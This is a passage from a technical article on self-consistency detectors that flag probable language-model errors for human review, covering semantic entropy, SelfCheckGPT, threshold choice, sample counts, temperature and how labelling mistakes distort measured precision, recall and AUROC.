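# Self-Consistency Error Detectors in Human Review Queues: Precision, Recall and the Choice of Threshold

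## How disagreement between samples sends an answer to human review

A self-consistency detector finds probable mistakes in the output of a language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. A language model can give different answers to the same question, even when the wording is identical. The detector samples several answers to one question from one model and treats disagreement among them as a sign of error. Its main appeal is that it doesn't require a record of the correct answer, which nobody has in ordinary use. An organisation that shows a model's answers to patients or clients can use the detector to decide which answers a person should check first and which can be sent without review.

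### Why one question has several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text mentioned the footballer many times gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a low one. After "John Smith is a", many professions have similar probabilities, so the next word depends largely on the draw. The model predicts each new token from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn, so an early draw can change the whole answer.

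How much chance enters depends on the temperature, a setting that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines as the "amount of randomness injected into the response". Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lowering T below 1 makes the likelier tokens more probable and the rest less probable, and as T approaches 0, the probability of choosing the likeliest token approaches 1.

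*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein. Under identical instructions, a model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation and the wrong answer. Suppose the model gives the final letter C a probability of 60 percent and D a probability of 40 percent at temperature 1, so that about six answers in ten end in C. At temperature 0.1, the ratio of the two probabilities rises from 1.5 to 1 to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and about 98 percent of answers end in C. A user who saw only low-temperature answers could not tell how close the two probabilities were at temperature 1.

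Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces it to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum, and the order of addition on a server can change with the number of requests it is handling. A review system should therefore store the answer it served, because running the model again may not reproduce it.

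### Why disagreement may point to an error

Disagreement between sampled answers does not by itself show that they are wrong, but the literature offers two arguments for linking disagreement to error. Manakul and colleagues argue that when the training text covered a subject well, sampled responses tend to contain the same facts, whereas invented facts have nothing to keep them consistent and tend to diverge or contradict one another. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) hypothesizes that correct answers agree more than wrong ones, because many lines of working can lead to the one correct answer to a sum, while a mistake can lead to almost any answer. A later textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), gives this as the intuition behind the self-consistency method.

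Both arguments assume that wrong answers differ between samples, but some do not. If a misconception was common in the training text, the model may repeat it in every sample, and drawing more samples will not reveal the error. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. Samples can also disagree when none of them is wrong, because some questions have two acceptable answers.

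### One case through the queue

Suppose a hospital pharmacist puts the sotorasib question to a system with a detector attached. The system first generates the served answer, which the pharmacist will receive unless it is held back. It then generates extra samples, which nobody needs to read. Farquhar and colleagues draw the served answer at temperature 0.1 and ten extra samples at temperature 1. Manakul and colleagues use temperature 0 for the served answer and temperature 1 for twenty extra samples. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) also uses temperature 0 for the served answer and a high temperature for the comparison samples.

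The served answer is generated at a low temperature to keep it close to the model's most probable answer, while the detector's samples are drawn at a higher temperature so that alternatives appear. With the 60–40 split above, ten samples at temperature 1 have less than a 1 percent chance of all giving the same letter. At temperature 0.1, all ten would agree about 84 percent of the time, so the detector would usually find no disagreement.

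Suppose the served answer is G12C, and of ten samples, six also give G12C and four give G12D. The system turns this into a disagreement score, which is higher when the samples agree less. The simplest version is the share of samples that differ from the served answer, here 0.4. In practice, the system must also recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. It then compares the score with a preset threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, the system flags the answer and puts it in the review queue, an ordered list of flagged answers that people check before anyone uses them. If only one sample had differed, the score would have been 0.1 and the pharmacist would have received the answer at once, with no human check.

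The flagged answer in this case is correct, so a reviewer spends a few minutes on a false alarm, looking up the drug and confirming the target before releasing the answer. The score can't be used to avoid this work, because it measures only how widely the model's answers spread, not which letter is right.

Some current models do not allow the two-temperature design. Anthropic's platform notes state that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 return an error if a request sets a non-default temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes a similar error from a small GPT-5 model that accepts only a temperature of 1. According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another thread on that forum, reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none", which is its default. When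 the temperature is fixed, the served answer is one more draw from the same distribution as the samples. In the sotorasib case, it would be wrong four times in ten. A designer might then prefer to serve the most common answer, which is the older use of repeated sampling.

### Choosing an answer and doubting it

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency as a way to get better answers, not to catch bad ones. Their method samples many lines of reasoning, takes the final answer from each, and returns the most frequent one:

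$$\hat{a}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}(a_i=a)$$

Here m is the number of samples, a_i is the final answer of sample i, and the sum counts the votes for each candidate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the vote can work even for a model that is usually wrong. If the model reaches the correct answer only 30 percent of the time but its wrong answers differ from one another, the correct answer still gets the most votes.

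The same ten samples can therefore be used both to choose an answer by vote and to flag that answer for review. Suppose three samples give the correct answer and the other seven each give a different wrong one. The vote returns the correct answer, but a detector that scores it finds that 70 percent of the samples disagree with it, and flags it. The vote picks the answer with the most support, while the detector measures how little support that answer has. Wang and colleagues themselves proposed low consistency as an indicator that the model has low confidence. Voting and detection should be kept separate in a review queue, because voting changes which answers the system serves and therefore how many of them are wrong. Results from testing a detector on single low-temperature answers may not hold for answers chosen by vote.

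In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) count the votes for the most common answer among k samples and withhold that answer when the count falls below a set fraction of k. This is abstention, which they write as a function that takes a model and a question and returns true or false. The same function can flag answers for human review. A chatbot that declines to reply and a clinic that sends the case to a doctor can use the same calculation and threshold, and withhold the same answers.

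When a chatbot abstains from a correct answer, the user loses it, whereas a review queue keeps the answer but delays it and takes some of a reviewer's time. A wrong answer that a chatbot withholds does no harm but leaves the question open, while a reviewer may be able to supply the right answer. The queue keeps a wrong answer out of use until it is reviewed, but the error is corrected only if the reviewer notices it. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a clinical system that accepts some outputs and routes others to review, and it attributes the drop in accepted errors to deferral "rather than diagnostic correction".

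### Counting what the detector catches

A detector's value becomes clear over many cases. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the detector's threshold produces the following counts.

| | Flagged for review | Released without review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The error rate, or base rate, is the share of all the model's answers that are wrong, 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, 70 of 100, or 70 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags, 180 of 900, or 20 percent. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, 70 of 250, or 28 percent. The last three rates and the load of 250 reviews all result from one choice of threshold. Recall, the false alarm rate and the load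 make up the detector's operating point. A lower threshold can only add answers to the queue, so recall and the false alarm rate can rise but not fall.

The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the detector flags, which is 20 percent here. Correct answers make up a much larger share of the review queue, 72 percent, because they outnumber wrong answers nine to one before any are flagged. The detector is still useful even though reviewers find nothing wrong with about seven in ten flagged answers, because the queue of 250 contains 70 errors, compared with about 25 in a random sample of the same size.

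The 30 missed errors are harder to see because they are among the 750 released answers, which nobody reviews. They make up 4 percent of those answers. Reviewers can calculate precision from their own records, which show whether each flagged answer was right, but not recall, because those records leave out the missed errors.

### What makes a queue high-stakes

A review queue is high-stakes when reviewers are few and a missed error does harm outside the system, reaching a patient, client or court before anyone has checked it. Farquhar and colleagues cite fabricated legal precedents and risks to life in radiology among the problems that keep language models out of such work. If each check takes six minutes, reviewing the 250 flagged answers above takes 25 hours, and reviewing all 1,000 takes 100. An organisation with 100 hours available could do without the detector, but one with fewer than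 25 must leave part of the queue unread or raise the threshold and let more errors through.

These conditions also undermine the most natural way of choosing a threshold. Feng and colleagues choose theirs on a set of questions with known answers. For a detector that uses token probabilities, they state the rule explicitly: choose the threshold that minimizes the number of correct answers withheld plus wrong answers released. By that count, the detector in the table makes 210 mistakes, withholding 180 correct answers and releasing 30 wrong ones. Releasing every answer without review would make only 100. By this rule, having no queue is better than using the detector, because the rule gives a few minutes of a pharmacist's time the same weight as a wrong drug target in a patient's file.

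## Computing a disagreement score

The threshold applies to a disagreement score, which designers can compute from the same samples in several ways. In the earlier sotorasib question, the system serves the answer G12C and draws ten samples, of which six give G12C, three give G12D and one gives G12V, a third mutation of the same protein. Every score below starts from these three groups, but the scores do not all rank this answer the same way against others in the queue.

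### Counting matches

The share of samples that differ from the served answer is one minus the agreement share, the fraction that match it:

$$d=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(a_i=a_0)$$

Here a_0 is the served answer, a_i is the answer in sample i, and n is the number of samples. The score is again 0.4. If the system had served G12D, the same samples would have given a score of 0.7.

Feng and colleagues call their vote count, the size of the largest group among k samples, the plurality index:

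$$\mathrm{plu}=\max_{a}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(a_j=a)$$

In the example, the index is 6 out of 10 samples, so a threshold of 70 percent would flag the answer. Subtracting the largest group's share of the samples from one converts the index to a disagreement score, which is again 0.4.

The plurality index does not depend on which answer the system serves. If the system served G12D, the index would still be 0.4, although seven of the ten samples contradict that answer. The agreement share is safer when the system generates the served answer separately. When the system serves the winner of a vote, the two scores are the same.

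The largest group also tends to look larger in a small sample than it really is, which lowers the disagreement score. If a model is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, the true disagreement is 0.5, but one side usually leads by chance in ten samples, and the average score is only about 0.38. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) shows that, for yes-or-no questions, this bias is at most √(1/(2πn)) with n samples, which is 0.13 for ten samples and 0.09 for twenty.

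### Comparing sentence by sentence

Counting matches works for a name or a number, but two sampled paragraphs almost never match as wholes. Manakul and colleagues therefore score each sentence of the served answer against each complete sample. In the version that performed best, a language model reads one sample and replies whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the score of sentence i is the average over N samples:

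$$S(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_i^n$$

For the sentence "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C", the ten samples give six yeses and four noes, so the score is 0.4 once more.

Another version replaces the language model with a small classifier for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the average probability of contradiction across the samples. If the classifier gives 0.05 for each of the six matching samples and 0.95 for each of the other four, the sentence scores 0.41. Manakul and colleagues suggest that this version may be the most practical, because it performs almost as well as the best one with much less computation.

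Both versions can produce false disagreement when a sample omits a fact. Suppose a served biography gives a birth date that half of the samples don't mention. Those samples don't support the sentence, so the language model should reply "no", although nothing contradicts the date. The classifier version ignores the "neither" outcome and computes its probability from the other two, so a sample that omits the date still adds something to the score.

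### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues gave the method its current form in a larger study published in *Nature* in 2024.

The detector first sorts the samples into groups by mutual entailment, so two answers share a group if each implies the other. The first sample starts a group. The detector compares each later sample with the first member of every group, and a sample that matches none of them starts a new group. The comparison has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own does not imply "The capital of France is Paris", but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

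The detector then estimates the probability P(c|x) that an answer to question x has meaning c, and computes the entropy of these probabilities:

$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x)$$

The standard version adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group, adjusts them for length and rescales the totals so that they sum to one. Many commercial services do not report those probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also define a discrete version, which uses each group's share of the samples. For groups of 6, 3 and 1 the discrete version gives:

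$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90$$

The score uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. It is 0 when all ten samples share one meaning and 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning.

Entropy separates cases that the agreement share treats as equal. If the system serves the majority answer, the agreement share gives 0.4 both for groups of 6 and 4 and for a group of 6 with four single answers, but their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23. The two scores can also rank cases in opposite orders. An even split of 5 and 5 ranks below the sotorasib answer by entropy, at 0.69, but above it by agreement share, at 0.5 against 0.4.

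### Ties and jumps in the threshold

With ten samples, every score based on counting has a short list of possible values.

| Disagreement score | Value for groups of 6, 3 and 1 | Possible values with ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| One minus agreement share | 0.4 | 11 |
| One minus share of largest group | 0.4 | 10 |
| Sentence score from yes-or-no replies | 0.4 | 11 |
| Number of groups | 3 | 10 |
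| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.90 | 39 |

Ten samples can form 42 patterns of group sizes, but three pairs of patterns have equal entropy, so entropy can take 39 values. Few of these lie at the low end, where most thresholds would fall if the samples usually agree. The lowest values are 0 for full agreement, 0.33 for one sample that differs from the rest, and 0.50 for groups of 8 and 2.

Many answers therefore tie, so the number flagged changes in jumps as the threshold moves. Suppose that of 1,000 answers, 600 have an agreement-share score of 0, 150 score 0.1 and 250 score higher. Any threshold from 0.1 up to just under 0.2 flags 250 answers, and any from 0 up to just under 0.1 flags 400. A team with time for 300 reviews can't set a threshold that flags exactly 300. It can check the 250 and then 50 of the 150 answers tied at 0.1, but it can't use the score to choose those 50. It could pick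 them at random or start with the answers where an error would do the most harm.

The 600 answers that score zero are harder to separate, because lowering the threshold further would flag every answer. Token probabilities do not separate them in the standard version of semantic entropy. When there is only one group, rescaling gives it a probability of one, so the entropy is zero however low the token probabilities were.

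### The original experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Six models each answered 400 questions from every set in single sentences, giving 30 combinations of model and question set. Some of the sets come with reference passages, which they withheld because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. GPT-4 judged each served answer against the reference answer.

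AUROC is the probability that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random correct one. Semantic entropy's AUROC averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, reached 0.691, so grouping answers by meaning accounts for much of the result. Showing the model its own samples and asking whether its answer was true gave 0.698. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, gave 0.687. The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the standard one.

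The method targets arbitrary errors, but the test counted every wrong answer, including any misconception that a model repeated in all its samples. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call their results a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. That is fair for their claim, but a review queue has to catch wrong answers whatever their cause, so for a queue 0.790 is the result rather than a lower bound. At 0.790, a random wrong answer ranks below a random correct one about a fifth of the time.

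The six models date from 2023 and have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) repeated much of the design with newer models. Discrete semantic entropy from five samples still worked on Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, but its AUROC was 0.87 on arithmetic and only 0.69 on trivia.

### How many samples to draw

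A small number of samples can all agree on a wrong answer by chance. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80 percent of the time, the chance that every sample repeats it is 33 percent with five samples, 11 percent with ten and 1 percent with twenty. Extra samples can't expose an error that the model always repeats. *SAC3* (2023) reports that a significant portion of the answers in a set of only wrong answers had highly consistent samples.

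More samples can also produce more false alarms if the threshold stays the same. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 95 percent of the time, and the system flags any answer with at least one dissenting sample. The system then flags the correct answer 40 percent of the time with ten samples and 64 percent with twenty.

Entropy changes with the sample count for another reason. A small sample misses rare meanings, so the discrete estimate is too low on average. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the leading term of this bias for large n as (r − 1)/(2n) nats, where r is the number of possible meanings and n is the number of samples. With three meanings, the shortfall is roughly 0.1 nats at ten samples and 0.2 at five. An organisation that tunes a threshold with ten samples should not keep it after switching to five.

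McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the shortfall by comparing ten-sample estimates with entropy from 100 samples. They borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If k groups appear among n samples and f_1 of them contain only one sample, the estimated number of meanings is:

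$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

For groups of 6, 3 and 1, this gives 30/9, or about 3.3 meanings instead of the 3 observed. The formula fails when every sample forms its own group, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second estimate based on how strongly the answers in each pair imply each other. With Llama 3.1 on biomedical questions, their correction cut the mean squared error, measured against the 100-sample value, from 1.68 to 0.80.

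A more accurate entropy estimate helps a review queue only if it ranks errors better. McCabe and colleagues found that their corrected entropy ranked errors better than the other entropy estimates. Two estimates of the number of meanings did better still, and matched or beat most of the more complicated scores they were compared with. The models tested had at most 12 billion parameters. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another estimator for small samples and notes that no unbiased estimator of discrete entropy exists in general.

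Ciosek and colleagues try to extract more information from each sample. Their estimator starts with a range of plausible probabilities for each meaning and narrows it as samples arrive, so agreement between two samples counts for less than agreement among ten. If a question has two possible meanings and every split between them is equally plausible at first, two matching samples give an expected entropy of 0.46 and ten give 0.25. The discrete formula gives 0 in both cases. The full method also uses the model's probability for each sampled answer, which helps distinguish some answers that would otherwise all score zero. It keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples.

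On average, this method needed 59 percent of the samples to reach the same AUROC as the estimators of Farquhar and colleagues. The gain is largest with very few samples. For Llama 2 on trivia, AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.737 with two samples, but only from 0.734 to 0.763 with five. The method requires a set of earlier questions from which to estimate how many meanings to expect. It also requires access to answer probabilities, so it can't run on a service that returns only text.

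Evidence on SelfCheckGPT, the sentence-by-sentence method, also favours using few samples. Manakul and colleagues found that increasing the samples from 4 to 20 raised the correlation between passage scores and human ratings only from 0.76 to 0.78. In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) compared 5 samples with 20 on factual questions answered by Llama 3.1. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.54 in both cases, but the time per question rose from 8.4 to 14.1 seconds. For a version that generates multiple-choice questions, the time rose from 29 to 62 seconds and the area fell from 0.51 to 0.50.

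The result from Gupta and colleagues is weaker support than it looks. A random detector's area under the precision-recall curve equals the error rate, and three other models in the same paper got 46 to 50 percent of these questions wrong. If Llama 3.1 did about as badly, a score of 0.54 is barely better than chance, and there was little signal for extra samples to improve. The comparison also leaves out the number of possible thresholds. Five samples allow only six values of the agreement share, so a team that draws fewer samples has less control over its review load.

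### Temperature and the test for equal meaning

Even a modest cut in temperature can cause false agreement. Feng and colleagues sample at 0.7. An alternative answer with a probability of 10 percent at temperature 1 has a probability of about 4 percent at 0.7, so the chance that ten samples all miss it rises from 35 to 65 percent. Raising the temperature has the opposite effect. Going from 1 to 2 turns a 95–5 split between two answers into roughly 81–19, which makes a nearly certain answer look doubtful.

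Other sampling settings matter in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues sampled each token only from the most likely candidates that together make up 90 percent of the probability. Under that rule, a token with a probability of 95 percent is always chosen, and the alternatives to it never appear in any sample. They report that their method was not particularly sensitive to such details. A server that stores replies and returns the same text for a repeated request would be a more serious problem, because every sample would then agree.

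The test for equal meaning can be too strict. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples answered the question "When was BSkyB's digital service launched?" with 1998 and others with 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the detector put the answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. In a legal file, where a deadline may depend on the day, separating them could be right. A team should therefore check the test on pairs of answers from its own field before it tunes any threshold.

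A looser test can count contradictory answers as equivalent. For short answers in biographies, Farquhar and colleagues treated two answers as equivalent if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. Suppose the first sampled answer about sotorasib is just "KRAS", and the next two are "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D". Both later answers imply the first, and neither contradicts it. If the detector compares new samples only with the first member of each group, it puts all three in one group and the entropy is zero, even though "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" contradict each other.

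No equivalence test can help when a question has many correct answers. McCabe and colleagues assembled 131 such questions, some with hundreds of acceptable answers. High entropy on them shows only that the samples vary, so a queue that receives many questions like these will fill with correct answers.

### Long answers

A discharge summary or legal memo contains many claims, and a single score for the whole text can obscure a wrong one. Manakul and colleagues score a passage by averaging its sentence scores. If one sentence in ten scores 1 and the others score 0, the passage scores 0.1 and may go out unreviewed. Flagging a document on its highest sentence score, or sending the reviewer only the suspect sentences, can avoid this.

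A single sentence can mix true and false facts, as Manakul and colleagues acknowledge. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) therefore compares individual facts across the samples, and it reports that fact-level scores help correct errors more than sentence-level scores do.

Regenerating a whole biography and comparing the versions doesn't work well, because one version may describe a person's family where another describes their career. Farquhar and colleagues instead check each claim in a GPT-4 biography separately. A language model splits the biography into claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answers each question three times. The detector computes the entropy of those three answers together with the original claim, then averages over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question are refusals such as "unknown", the detector sets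 that question's entropy to the maximum.

The test covered 21 biographies with 150 claims, 45 of them wrong. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each one was likely to be true. The set is small, and the researchers say the main source of errors is how the questions were written, because some miss the point of the claim. Such a question can produce varied answers about a true claim, or consistent answers that don't address the false part of a wrong one.

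Gupta and colleagues use a shorter procedure called ConFactCheck. It picks out names, dates and numbers, writes one question for each and has a model answer it again at a low temperature. In their illustration, the original text lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006, while the new answer lists 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the procedure marks the years as wrong. It also checks whether the model was confident in the facts that matched.

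Whether a flag is a false alarm depends on what counts as an error. In one example, a model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it was built in 1952, when construction ran from 1871 to 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the answer, and the benchmark counted the flag as a false alarm because the name was right. A reviewer approving the whole text would probably have wanted the flag.

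### The cost in extra generations

For a short answer, Farquhar and colleagues generate ten samples in addition to the served answer. Grouping the samples takes from 9 comparisons if all agree to 45 if all differ, and each comparison checks entailment in both directions. For 1,000 answers, this requires 10,000 extra generations and between 18,000 and 90,000 entailment checks, although a small model can do the checks. Ciosek and colleagues consider ten generations per question prohibitively expensive in many practical cases.

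Long texts take far more computation. With twenty samples and a passage of eight sentences, the yes-or-no version of SelfCheckGPT needs 20 extra passages and 160 judgements. The biographies of Farquhar and colleagues contained about seven claims each, and each claim needed two requests for questions and 18 new answers, or roughly 140 generations per biography before any entailment checks. ConFactCheck averaged only 3.8 model calls on short factual questions, including one call to compare the facts. That is too few for a finely graded score. An answer with three facts can score only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so large ties return to the queue.

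## Labels and error rates in the test set

A team estimates a detector's recall and false alarm rate by running it on a test set, a collection of answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. The estimates apply to a review queue only if the test set resembles the answers the queue will receive. Published benchmarks often differ from a working queue in what counts as an error and how common errors are, and some of their labels are wrong.

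### Claims, sentences and documents

The same text has different error rates depending on whether the team counts claims, sentences or whole documents. If each of k claims in a document is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that the document contains at least one wrong claim is:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 2 percent of claims wrong and ten claims to a document, 18 percent of documents contain an error. Aigazine, an AI news site, gives a measured example from the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model. An AI grader with web access marked about 0.8 percent of the claims from GPT-5.2 Thinking as wrong, but found at least one major error in 5.8 percent of its responses. The 5.8 percent figure leaves out responses with only minor errors, so the share with any error is probably higher.

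In practice, errors cluster in the same documents, so fewer documents contain an error than the formula predicts. Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on WikiBio, a set of 238 biographical passages (1,908 sentences) written by GPT-3. Annotators marked 39.9 percent of the sentences as entirely wrong. If those sentences were scattered at random, fewer than one in a thousand eight-sentence passages would contain only such sentences, but 32 of the 238 passages did.

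The unit of the test should be whatever a reviewer opens and releases as one item. Suppose a detector has a false alarm rate of 5 percent per sentence, and one flagged sentence is enough to send a discharge summary to review. If the false alarms are independent, the detector flags 64 percent of error-free twenty-sentence summaries. Judging the size of the review queue from the sentence-level rate would therefore greatly underestimate it.

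The error rate depends on the definition of an error as much as on the unit. The WikiBio annotators also marked 631 sentences as partly wrong. Counting those as errors raises the error rate from 39.9 to 73.0 percent. For a system that answers from documents, the team must also decide whether an error is a false statement or one that the documents do not support. A true statement about a patient that is missing from the patient's record is an error only under the second definition.

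Annotators' habits can also become part of the definition. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains classifiers to detect statements that a source text does not support, using one benchmark for both training and testing. It acknowledges that the training and test labels follow the same annotation convention, so a classifier could score well by learning only that convention.

### Automatic labels and human judgement

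Expert labels are expensive, so many benchmarks use a program to compare each answer with a reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which was designed for summaries and scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The program marks an answer wrong if its score falls below a cutoff, such as 0.3.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how ROUGE-L mislabels answers. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a full sentence that named Jane Austen and gave the publication date as 1813. The reference answer was just "1813". Only one of the reply's twelve words matches the reference, so the ROUGE-L score is about 0.15 and the program marks the correct answer wrong. In another example, the reply "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", and the program accepts it even though the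 number is wrong.

Janiak and colleagues measured how much such labels affect detector results. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered more than 11,000 questions from three sets: real Google searches, trivia, and questions about encyclopedia passages that the models were not shown. The researchers used the same sampling settings as Farquhar and colleagues. They labelled the served answers once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini, which compared each answer with the reference and marked it correct, incorrect or a refusal. The table gives AUROC for Mistral on the Google searches. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's words were under the model, and the last row uses only the answer's length in words or tokens.

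| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Answer length scored best of the three under ROUGE-L because ROUGE-L marks long answers wrong even when they are correct. The paper's headline figure is a 45.9 percent drop for perplexity, but it divides the fall by the lower score. Measured from the starting value, the drop is 31.5 percent, which still removed about three quarters of perplexity's advantage over guessing. Semantic entropy was less affected, and for Llama its average over the three sets rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760.

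The measured error rate also depended on the labeling method. For Mistral on the Google searches, it was 92 percent with ROUGE-L labels and 61 percent with GPT-4o-mini labels. A team that planned its reviewers' hours from the first figure would expect about 50 percent more errors than a team that used the second.

To find out which labels to trust, the researchers had three people assess each of 200 Mistral answers. ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini each identified about 96 percent of the answers that people judged wrong. When GPT-4o-mini marked an answer wrong, people agreed 74 percent of the time, against 40 percent for ROUGE-L. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases by selecting answers on which the two methods conflicted. The results therefore support using a model instead of word overlap, but a team cannot use them to estimate how often a model's labels are wrong on ordinary answers.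 The annotators were volunteers from among the researchers' friends and acquaintances, which is reasonable for trivia but would not be for drug interactions.

Refusals need their own label because a refusal does not put a false statement in front of a patient. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as errors, and Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 encyclopedia questions when given example answers first. If the model refuses in every sample, the disagreement score is zero, so a test that counts refusals as errors would record a missed error that no reviewer needed to catch.

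### How wrong labels distort the results

Some labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the disagreement score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that such mistakes pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any particular detector. The size of the effect is easy to derive. Let a be the share of answers labelled wrong that are really correct, and b the share of answers labelled correct that are really wrong. Now pick one answer with each label. Both labels are right with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and both are wrong with probability ab, in which case the comparison runs backwards. Otherwise the two answers are of the same kind, and the detector ranks them either way with equal probability. If A is the true AUROC, the measured value is:

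$$A_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(1-a-b)(A-0.5)$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the labeller mislabels 5 percent of both the wrong and the correct answers. It labels 140 answers as wrong, of which 45 are correct, so a is 32 percent, while b is under 1 percent. A true AUROC of 0.80 would then be measured as 0.70. If half of the answers were wrong, the same labeller would lower it only to 0.77. Mislabelling lowers the measured AUROC more when wrong answers are rare, because mislabelled correct answers then make up a larger share of the answers labelled as wrong.

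The earlier detector, with a recall of 70 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent, would appear to have a recall of only 54 percent in this test. Its precision would change little, from 28 to 30 percent. The measured error rate would be 14 percent instead of 10. A team can correct the measured error rate if experts have checked a random subset of the labels and found how often each kind of labeling mistake occurs. In this example, (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) gives the original 10 percent.

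Labelling mistakes that correlate with a detector's score are harder to correct for, because they can raise the detector's measured performance as well as lower it. Santilli and colleagues compared eight detectors under seven labelling methods, using four models and four sets of questions. The ranking of the detectors changed with the labelling method. Baselines that used only answer length were competitive when the labels came from word overlap, but came last when a language model did the labelling. Four people labelled each of 450 answers, and the language models' labels agreed best with the human ones.

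The researchers warn that bias can return if the same model both labels the answers and forms part of the detector. In Gupta and colleagues' tests of ConFactCheck, GPT-4.1-mini has both roles. It decides whether the regenerated facts match the original ones and whether the answers in the question sets are right. If it wrongly treats two names as equivalent in both roles, the detector and the label are both wrong in the same way, and the result is scored as a success. Nobody has shown that this inflated the published results, but using a different labelling model would have removed the doubt.

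Human labels also contain mistakes. In WikiBio, two annotators labeled the same 201 sentences. Their agreement on whether a sentence contained any error was 0.748 by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With errors in nearly three quarters of sentences, that kappa corresponds to disagreement on about one sentence in ten. Where the two differed, Manakul and colleagues kept the more severe label. This could have raised the error rate of the whole set by about one percentage point at most, since only 201 sentences had two labels. A team that applied the rule to every answer in a set where errors are rare could label many correct answers as errors. Asking a third expert to settle disagreements would be safer.

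### Benchmarks that give the answer away

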